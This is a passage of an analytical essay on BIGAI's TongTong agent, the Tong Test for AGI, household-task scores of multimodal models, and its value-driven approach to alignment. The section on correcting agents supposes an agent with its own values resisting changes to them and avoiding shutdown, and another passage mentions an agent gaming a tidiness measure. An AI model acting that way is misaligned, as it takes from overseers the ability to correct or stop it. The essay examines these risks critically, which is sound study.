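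The agent succeeds if it brings the world from any state in the first set to any state in the second. The height requirement rules out taking the frame down and laying it straight on the floor. Neither set specifies the stool's position, so an agent that leaves it in the middle of the room still passes, unless the examiner adds that as a third feature. Features can also describe beliefs, such as how likely another person thinks it is that the keys are in a drawer, which allows social tasks.

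Peng and colleagues set five requirements for an AGI: it must be able to perform infinitely many tasks, generate its own tasks, have values aligned with human values, understand causes, and have a physical or virtual body. In their example, a household agent should respond to a crying baby even if nobody trained it to, and should not simply obey a small child who asks for sharp scissors.

Peng and colleagues defend the first requirement by arguing that if some number of tasks is too few to make a system general, adding one more won't be enough either. The same reasoning would imply that no number of grains makes a heap. Generality can come in degrees, and an infinite number of tasks is easy to reach on paper, since straightening a frame tilted by 12.1 degrees is a different task from straightening one tilted by 12.2. They accept that nobody can test infinitely many tasks and propose a finite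 sample, so the test's value depends on how varied that sample is.

The test covers five areas of ability: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, movement, and learning. Each has five levels, based on infant developmental milestones, expert judgement and the history of AI. A sixth scale, also with five levels, grades values from survival needs up to the good of the group. Clearing a table, for example, might require level 2 in vision, level 3 in movement, level 3 in reasoning and level 2 in values. An agent receives six scores, one for each scale, equal to the level of the hardest task it completes on that scale.

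To test values, the examiner gives the agent no instructions. An agent that moves a cup away from the edge of a table, for example, shows a concern for safety. One such act is weak evidence, because a programmed rule about cups would produce the same behaviour. The test would need to include many unrelated dangers to distinguish a general value from a rule.

Ben Goertzel, who heads the AI company SingularityNET, called the test "fairly reasonable" in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* (2023), but said it measures human-like general intelligence, not general intelligence as such. He also objected to treating any single test as decisive, because general intelligence has many dimensions on which systems will differ and, unlike temperature, is not defined precisely enough for an instrument to measure. He would use the Tong Test as one helpful tool among others.

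Peng and colleagues partly answer this objection by reporting six numbers. They also have a good case for common standards, since without them each laboratory could choose its own measure of success. But BIGAI's public statements reduce the six numbers to one, a child's age, and Goertzel's objection applies fully to that. Children's abilities develop roughly together, so a child's age is a good indication of what the child can do. An AI system can have a much larger vocabulary than a five-year-old and still be much worse at handling a cup.

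### How old is TongTong?

At TongTong's unveiling, BIGAI compared her to a child of three or four, and the abstract of Zhu's 2025 ICLR talk attributes that level to the Tong Test. The 2026 brochure puts her at the level of a child of five to six after "a large number of comparison tests".

The institute has not published TongTong's scores, the rule that converts levels into ages or the results of the comparison tests, and no outside group has reported repeating the assessment. *The Tong Test* is a proposal and contains no score for any agent. At the unveiling, BIGAI mentioned nearly 100 specialised tasks and more than 50 general ones, but these figures don't show how well she performed. The claimed ages are therefore the institute's assessment of its own agent on its own test. Peng and colleagues also intend to use the test scenes for training. New scenes prevent an agent from memorising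 the answers, but an agent trained in similar homes would still have an advantage over one that was not.

The claims about her inner life have even less support. BIGAI said in a video that TongTong "possesses a mind" and has her own joy, anger and sorrow, and the ICLR abstract calls her "self-conscious". Peng and colleagues suggest checking for self-awareness with the mirror test, in which an experimenter secretly puts a dot on a child's face and watches whether the child touches the dot after seeing a mirror. BIGAI has published no mirror test result for TongTong, and a developer could easily program the response.

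"AI gets a mind of its own", a feature published in *Science* on March 28, 2025, is sponsored publicity, not independent confirmation or a peer-reviewed paper. The Chinese text on BIGAI's website ends with a notice that BIGAI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, both of which Zhu directs, supported the article. The English text on the same page omits the notice, and the brochure lists the feature simply as a special report in *Science*. The feature contains no test scores. It says TongTong appears to be three to four years old, which describes the character's graphics.

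### Scores for other models

BIGAI has published detailed results for other companies' models. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents the institute's simulation platform, which has 115 indoor scenes and a virtual city. Its code is public. The platform's tests include eight kinds of household task. Two concern understanding objects (counting them and choosing gifts), three concern space (building with blocks, solving jigsaws and finding out what buttons do), and three are social activities (setting tables, tidying rooms and packing luggage).

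The method appears in more detail in an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments*. They tested 17 multimodal models, which process images as well as text, without retraining them. At each step a model received three views of the room and a list of objects with their positions, and replied with an action such as walking to an object or picking it up. Scoring varied by task. Tidying, for example, earned the percentage of items put in the right place. Averaging the published scores within each group gives these results out of 100, where the last column is the mean of all eight tasks:

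| Model | Objects | Space | Social | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.0 | 6.1 | 20.6 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.1 | 4.7 | 20.0 | 23.1 |
| o3 | 60.0 | 6.6 | 14.5 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5 | 52.5 | 4.4 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.9 | 5.1 | 14.4 | 20.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 54.7 | 4.9 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro | 46.4 | 8.1 | 12.0 | 19.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 4.2 | 10.6 | 18.8 |
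| Grok 3 | 51.1 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 18.6 |
| o4-mini | 52.2 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 39.2 | 6.8 | 11.0 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.5 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 16.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 46.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 14.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.2 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.3 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 11.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 20.1 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 6.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The low scores fit Zhu's view that language models cope badly with physical tasks, but the set-up may be part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues gave the models no memory system or other aids, which they acknowledge may have limited performance. The jigsaw results look especially odd, because all 17 models scored between 4.5 and 8, and Qwen-VL-Plus, one of the weakest overall, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 7.65 to 5.05. These scores probably reflect chance or trouble with the controls more than spatial reasoning. The newest model in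 the table, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so the results don't show how well current systems perform.

The same models did better on a more structured TongSIM test, in which a model interviews simulated guests, explores the room and then works out who should sit where. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 47.8 and GPT-5 averaged 42.7. Both handled conflicts between guests well, scoring about 86, and had the most trouble with preferences that depended on the room's layout.

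The household results cannot support TongTong's claimed age, because neither TongTong nor any child took the test. Zhang and colleagues measured no human baseline because they assumed that people could do the tasks reliably, though a four-year-old might well struggle to pack for a summer camp. Sun and colleagues did test people on a simpler task, collecting paper balls from cluttered rooms. People succeeded every time, and a trained software agent succeeded 60% of the time. Testing TongTong and some children on the eight household tasks would allow the first direct comparison, and BIGAI already has the platform to do it.

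## Value alignment by giving the agent values

BIGAI holds that a safe general agent should have values of its own, of the same kinds as human values. In the paper that proposed the Tong Test, Peng and colleagues argue that an agent with the same basic concerns as people already knows what a person might care about. It only has to learn how much a particular person cares about each thing, which it can do in a limited number of interactions.

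A household robot might start out valuing both safety and privacy. If an elderly man keeps sending it away when it follows him up the stairs, it can conclude that he prefers privacy to a small reduction in risk. A robot with no concept of privacy would have to rule out far more explanations, such as that he dislikes its colour.

The slogan "giving machines a heart" expresses the same idea. According to BIGAI's 2026 brochure, a general agent needs values and norms of conduct as well as knowledge. The brochure also cites the traditional principle 推己及人 (judging other people's feelings by one's own). On this view, an agent without needs would have no basis for judging other people's feelings.

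### Values, rewards and ratings

The Tong Test's five levels of value draw on Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and later psychological theories. Emotional and social values come between survival and the good of the group. Developers can set some values by hand, for example by giving human safety a high value, and the agent can then adjust them as people react to its actions.

In reinforcement learning, the "value" of a state is the total reward that an agent can expect from it if the agent keeps to a given way of choosing actions. A chess position, for example, has a high value if the player is likely to win from it, but that value is meaningless once the game is over. Peng and colleagues instead use "values" to mean preferences that an agent holds across tasks, such as preferring blue to red or cooperation to competition.

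The two kinds of value differ mostly in scope. Peng and colleagues accept that both drive an agent by giving it something to maximise, so their kind has a known problem, which is that the agent may maximise a measure without achieving what its designers intended. An agent that maximises a measure of tidiness may push everything into a cupboard, much as a game-playing program may exploit a flaw in the scoring.

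To align a language model, developers usually have people compare pairs of answers and train a second model to predict which answer they will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This shapes how the language model responds to requests. Zhu wants to give the agent values first, so that it notices for itself what needs doing. In his July 2026 speech as BIGAI's director, he described intelligence as exploration driven by inner values rather than passive fitting of outside data.

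In practice the two approaches overlap. Peng and colleagues include learning from human preferences among the ways to give an agent its values. Logogram's essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes how some language models learn to consult a written "constitution" of intended values.

Besides giving the agent good values, Peng and colleagues call it essential to build systems independent of it that regulate the tasks it sets itself and the actions it takes.

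### The scout experiment

The best evidence that an agent can learn a person's priorities quickly comes from Zhu's former group at UCLA. For *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022), Yuan, Gao and colleagues had American students play an online game with three simulated robots. Three of the nine authors, including Zhu, were also affiliated with BIGAI.

The student commands three robot scouts that must cross an unknown map of 20 by 20 squares. They have four goals on the way: saving time, inspecting suspected bombs, exploring the map and collecting gold. The game gives the student a weight for each goal, and the weights add up to 100%. The scouts do not see the weights and begin by assuming 25% for each.

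In each round, every scout proposes a route, which the student accepts or rejects. The scouts get only one set of answers per round, because otherwise the student could steer them by rejecting routes until the right one appeared. They always propose the routes they currently rate best. Other routes might draw more informative answers, but they would mislead the student about what the scouts had understood.

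Each answer is evidence about the weights. The scouts estimate the probability that a student will accept a route as

P(accept) = e^(β θ·f₁) / (e^(β θ·f₁) + e^(β θ·f₀))

θ is the list of four weights, f₁ is the expected result on each goal if the team's plan includes the route, and f₀ is the expected result if it doesn't. θ·f is the sum of the results, each multiplied by its weight, and β measures how reliably the student picks the better option.

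Suppose that a detour to a suspected bomb would raise the bomb score by 4 and lower the time score by 2, and that β is 1. A student with a weight of 0.7 on bombs and 0.1 on each other goal gains 0.7 × 4 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.6 from the detour and accepts it with a probability of 0.93. A student with 0.7 on time and 0.1 on each other goal loses 1.0 and accepts it with a probability of 0.27. So if the student accepts, the scouts shift weight towards bombs.

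The scouts also assume the student is trying to teach them. Three yes-or-no answers can be combined in eight ways, and a helpful student will choose the combination that moves the scouts' estimate closest to the true weights. The scouts therefore learn from the seven combinations the student didn't choose as well as from the one they received. People make similar inferences in conversation. When someone asks for warm coffee, the listener infers that they probably don't want it hot.

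The scouts also explain their proposals to the user. Yuan and colleagues compared three groups of students. The first saw only the proposed routes. The second also got a short reason, such as that a route was among the fastest. The third got both of these and a fuller account, with the costs of each route and the scouts' current estimate of the weights. The scouts used the same learning algorithm in all three groups. Of the 167 students who passed a test on the rules, the researchers excluded 19 for failing attention checks and 13 as statistical outliers, leaving 45 in each group.

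To measure success, they used Kendall's coefficient, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

| | Proposals only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between the scouts' ranking of the goals and the true one | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Student's grasp of the scouts' estimate | No improvement | Improved, steady after 75% of the game | Improved, steady after 50% of the game |
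| Average playing time | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

The scouts' estimates settled quickly, a quarter of the way through the game, after roughly four rounds, but they were far from exact. Four goals form six pairs, and a coefficient of 0.5 means the scouts put about 75% of the pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. Guessing would get 50%, and the scouts that gave no explanations got about 60%.

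Explanations clearly helped. The scouts learned about equally well with brief and full explanations (the difference between 0.4 and 0.5 was not statistically significant), but students who read the full ones understood the scouts better. These students also took about ten minutes longer. Explanations did not affect how much students trusted the scouts, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a disastrous mistake.

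In BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), Zhu called two-way, real-time learning the hardest part of the problem and the highlight of the work. This approach is an advance on methods that infer goals from recorded demonstrations, but the experiment only partly supports the institute's larger theory. The scouts knew in advance which four things could matter, which fits the idea that shared kinds of value make learning quick, but Yuan and colleagues did not test robots that lacked this knowledge. The students were also following weights that the game had assigned, so they did not have to express a conviction or change their minds. The scouts had no values of their own and adopted the student's.

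Other researchers start from similar assumptions. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues note that alignment in reinforcement learning typically relies on reward functions designed in advance.

### From one user to a safety laboratory

BIGAI's work in 2025 and 2026 puts more emphasis on the agent's own values. ValuePlanner, the 2026 household agent, has values of its own, which the scouts lacked, and its developers fix the weight of each one. Unlike the scouts, it does not learn its user's priorities. The two parts of the theory, giving the agent values and having it learn the user's, have therefore appeared in separate systems.

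Zhu goes further in the abstract of his 2025 ICLR talk, where he promises to show how morality and social norms emerge from the CUV framework "as a solution to AGI safety". A more cautious feature in *Science* that September, about BIGAI and a sister institute in Wuhan, lists alignment among the problems that "remain unresolved within current technical paradigms".

The institute's safety laboratory, one of the two municipal key laboratories, divides the problem into three stages. The first, value modelling, builds causes and values into an agent's design. The second, technical alignment, deals with what a finished system says and decides. Here the laboratory wants to combine outside supervision with mechanisms inside the system, an approach it calls "superalignment". The third stage regulates behaviour, especially that of humanoid robots, through ethical tests, safety grades and legislation.

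This laboratory is easily confused with another in Beijing that has "superalignment" in its name. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads that one, with Peking University as a partner, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*.

According to BIGAI's brochure, in 2024 the laboratory joined the Ministry of Public Security's annual cyber-defence exercise and assessed the safety of AI models using a red-team platform, which attacks a language model to find its weaknesses. It also released a standard for the lawful use of training data and says it gave expert advice on AI legislation. The brochure lists a draft AI law and the existing rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI services and ethics reviews.

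The brochure does not say what weaknesses the red team found or what the laboratory recommended to legislators. The work it describes mostly concerns language models, which Zhu expects to be a dead end. That focus is sensible because people use these systems, but it means the laboratory's practical record is not evidence that value-driven agents are safe.

### A simulated society

Zhu thinks nobody can fully understand an agent's values by studying that agent in isolation. He told *Science* that people are "bound by invisible contracts, like atoms held together by chemical bonds". He therefore wants to simulate a society and watch how its rules arise.

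His team released the first version of its Large Social Simulator in October 2024. The PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Zhu is chief scientist, leads the project with BIGAI and other partners. The simulator reproduces Optics Valley, a high-tech district of Wuhan, using anonymised data on 1.18 million people. Its simulated citizens, organisations (such as companies and schools) and government bodies each have their own cognitive architecture, skills and values. Zhu plans to extend the simulation from communities to cities and eventually to civilisations.

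The agents' values come partly from records of how people move. According to *Large Social Simulator*, a project page by one of BIGAI's collaborators, the software analyses routes to learn what individuals and groups prefer, such as efficiency, safety or convenience. It uses these preferences to predict where people will go.

A norm could emerge from such preferences. Suppose agents value both their time and the goodwill of others. An agent that jumps a queue saves a few minutes but loses goodwill, and if the loss is large enough, most agents will start to queue without a written rule. The same process can produce bad norms. If officials respond faster to bribes, bribery may become the norm in a simulated city, so a norm's emergence doesn't show that an AI system should follow it.

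Movement data has a related weakness. Someone who spends two hours a day on a bus may be unable to afford a flat near work, and a model that treats the journey as a preference will infer the wrong values. The simulator could still be useful for testing how agents behave in crowds, or whether a policy has unexpected effects.

There is little published evidence for these claims, so for now the simulator is a tool for studying alignment rather than a solution to it. Zhu said in June 2026 that it had proved useful in easing traffic and planning emergency evacuations, but he gave no figures. The *Science* feature explains the design and announces a plan to open the simulator to researchers abroad, but does not report an experiment in which a moral norm emerged.

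### Correcting an agent with its own goals

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine, they need to be certain that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". Yuan and colleagues open their paper with this passage, which applies especially to agents that set their own tasks.

If developers give a household agent slightly too much weight on tidiness, it might throw away papers that its owner wanted. If the owner then asks the manufacturer to lower the weight, the agent has a reason to prevent the change, because it would lead to untidier rooms, which are bad by the agent's present values. The value hierarchy makes the problem worse, because an agent that values its own survival also has a reason to avoid being switched off, unless another value outweighs it.

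The institute can reply that its design makes values easier to find and change. In a system like ValuePlanner, developers can read and edit the weight on each value, whereas a language model's tendencies are spread across billions of parameters. This advantage applies only to values that are written down. Peng and colleagues also allow for implicit values that the agent learns, which would be much harder to inspect.

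Their other safeguard is the separate regulator, which they propose but do not design. A simple regulator could enforce rules such as keeping knives away from children, but it would struggle to tell whether moving an old woman's medicine to a tidier shelf is helpful or dangerous, because that depends on what she remembers and can reach. A regulator that could make such judgements would need much of the agent's own intelligence, and people would then have to align the regulator too.

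Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China and dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, accepts part of Zhu's premise. According to Logogram, he believes intelligent machines need some freedom and initiative, so humans cannot completely control them. He has also speculated that fully aligning a language model with people would require giving it self-awareness. But he considers this unnecessary, because machine intelligence need not resemble human intelligence. If he is right, developers could avoid much of the risk by not building human-like drives.

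The objection is stronger than the replies so far. The scouts of 2022 were easy to correct because they wanted nothing for themselves, so their behaviour is little evidence of how an agent that does would respond. A better test would give an agent lasting values, let it start on a task of its own, and then try to change its values or turn it off. Even *Absolute Zero*, whose model set its own problems but had no such values, concluded that the model needed human oversight.

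Zhu seems less alarmed about the long term than some of his Chinese colleagues. In his July speech he complained that the public swings between believing AI can do anything and believing it will wipe out humanity, and he blamed media hype for much of AI's impact on society. His June speech was about how people can keep their agency and build trust with AI as agents spread through society. By contrast, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction, and he signed the 2023 call for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Huang Tiejun also signed the call. Zhu's position on regulation is visible mainly through his institute, which helps draft rules and wants legal limits on how robots behave.

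### Whose values

Peng and colleagues say that the separate regulator should keep an AGI in line with what human society as a whole values, rather than what particular people or organisations want. This is straightforward for basic needs, since nearly everyone wants to be safe and fed, but difficult when people disagree. The elderly man on the stairs wants the robot to leave him alone, but his daughter may want it to follow him everywhere. Both wishes are common and decent, and society has no single view on which should take priority. Somebody has to choose how to weigh them, and an organisation will run the regulator, so the AGI may still be kept in line with what particular people or organisations want.

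BIGAI's brochure is less neutral than the paper. It describes Chinese values and ethics as a complex system of judgements that comes "closer to" the ultimate social ethics that human civilisation is evolving towards. The brochure gives no evidence for this ranking, and someone from another tradition could make the same claim about their own. It also conflicts with the paper's ambition, unless Chinese ethics and the values of human society are the same.

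Some American analysts expect the Chinese state to decide which values AI systems have. Johnson argues that if China reaches AGI, the technology will be tied to Party-state governance, including how developers align it. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, go further, writing that the values put into such systems serve partly to advance and protect the Communist Party's priorities.

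The values in BIGAI's technical papers look much more ordinary. They include health, tidiness and achievement, and an American or a Brazilian could use the same list. The evidence for political influence comes from the institute's plans for its technology. Hannas and colleagues quote Zhu as saying that the simulator will help manage megacities and monitor population flows, and they cite a summary that describes its purpose as "social governance through early warning and analysis". The safety laboratory works with the police ministry. It also says it advised on China's rules on generative AI, which require services to uphold "core socialist values".

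BIGAI depends on the city and the ministries, so it is poorly placed to refuse if they ask it to write Party doctrine into TongTong. The theory would give it no grounds to refuse either, because the Tong Test ranks the good of the group as the highest level of value but does not specify who represents the group. None of this proves that BIGAI has done so.
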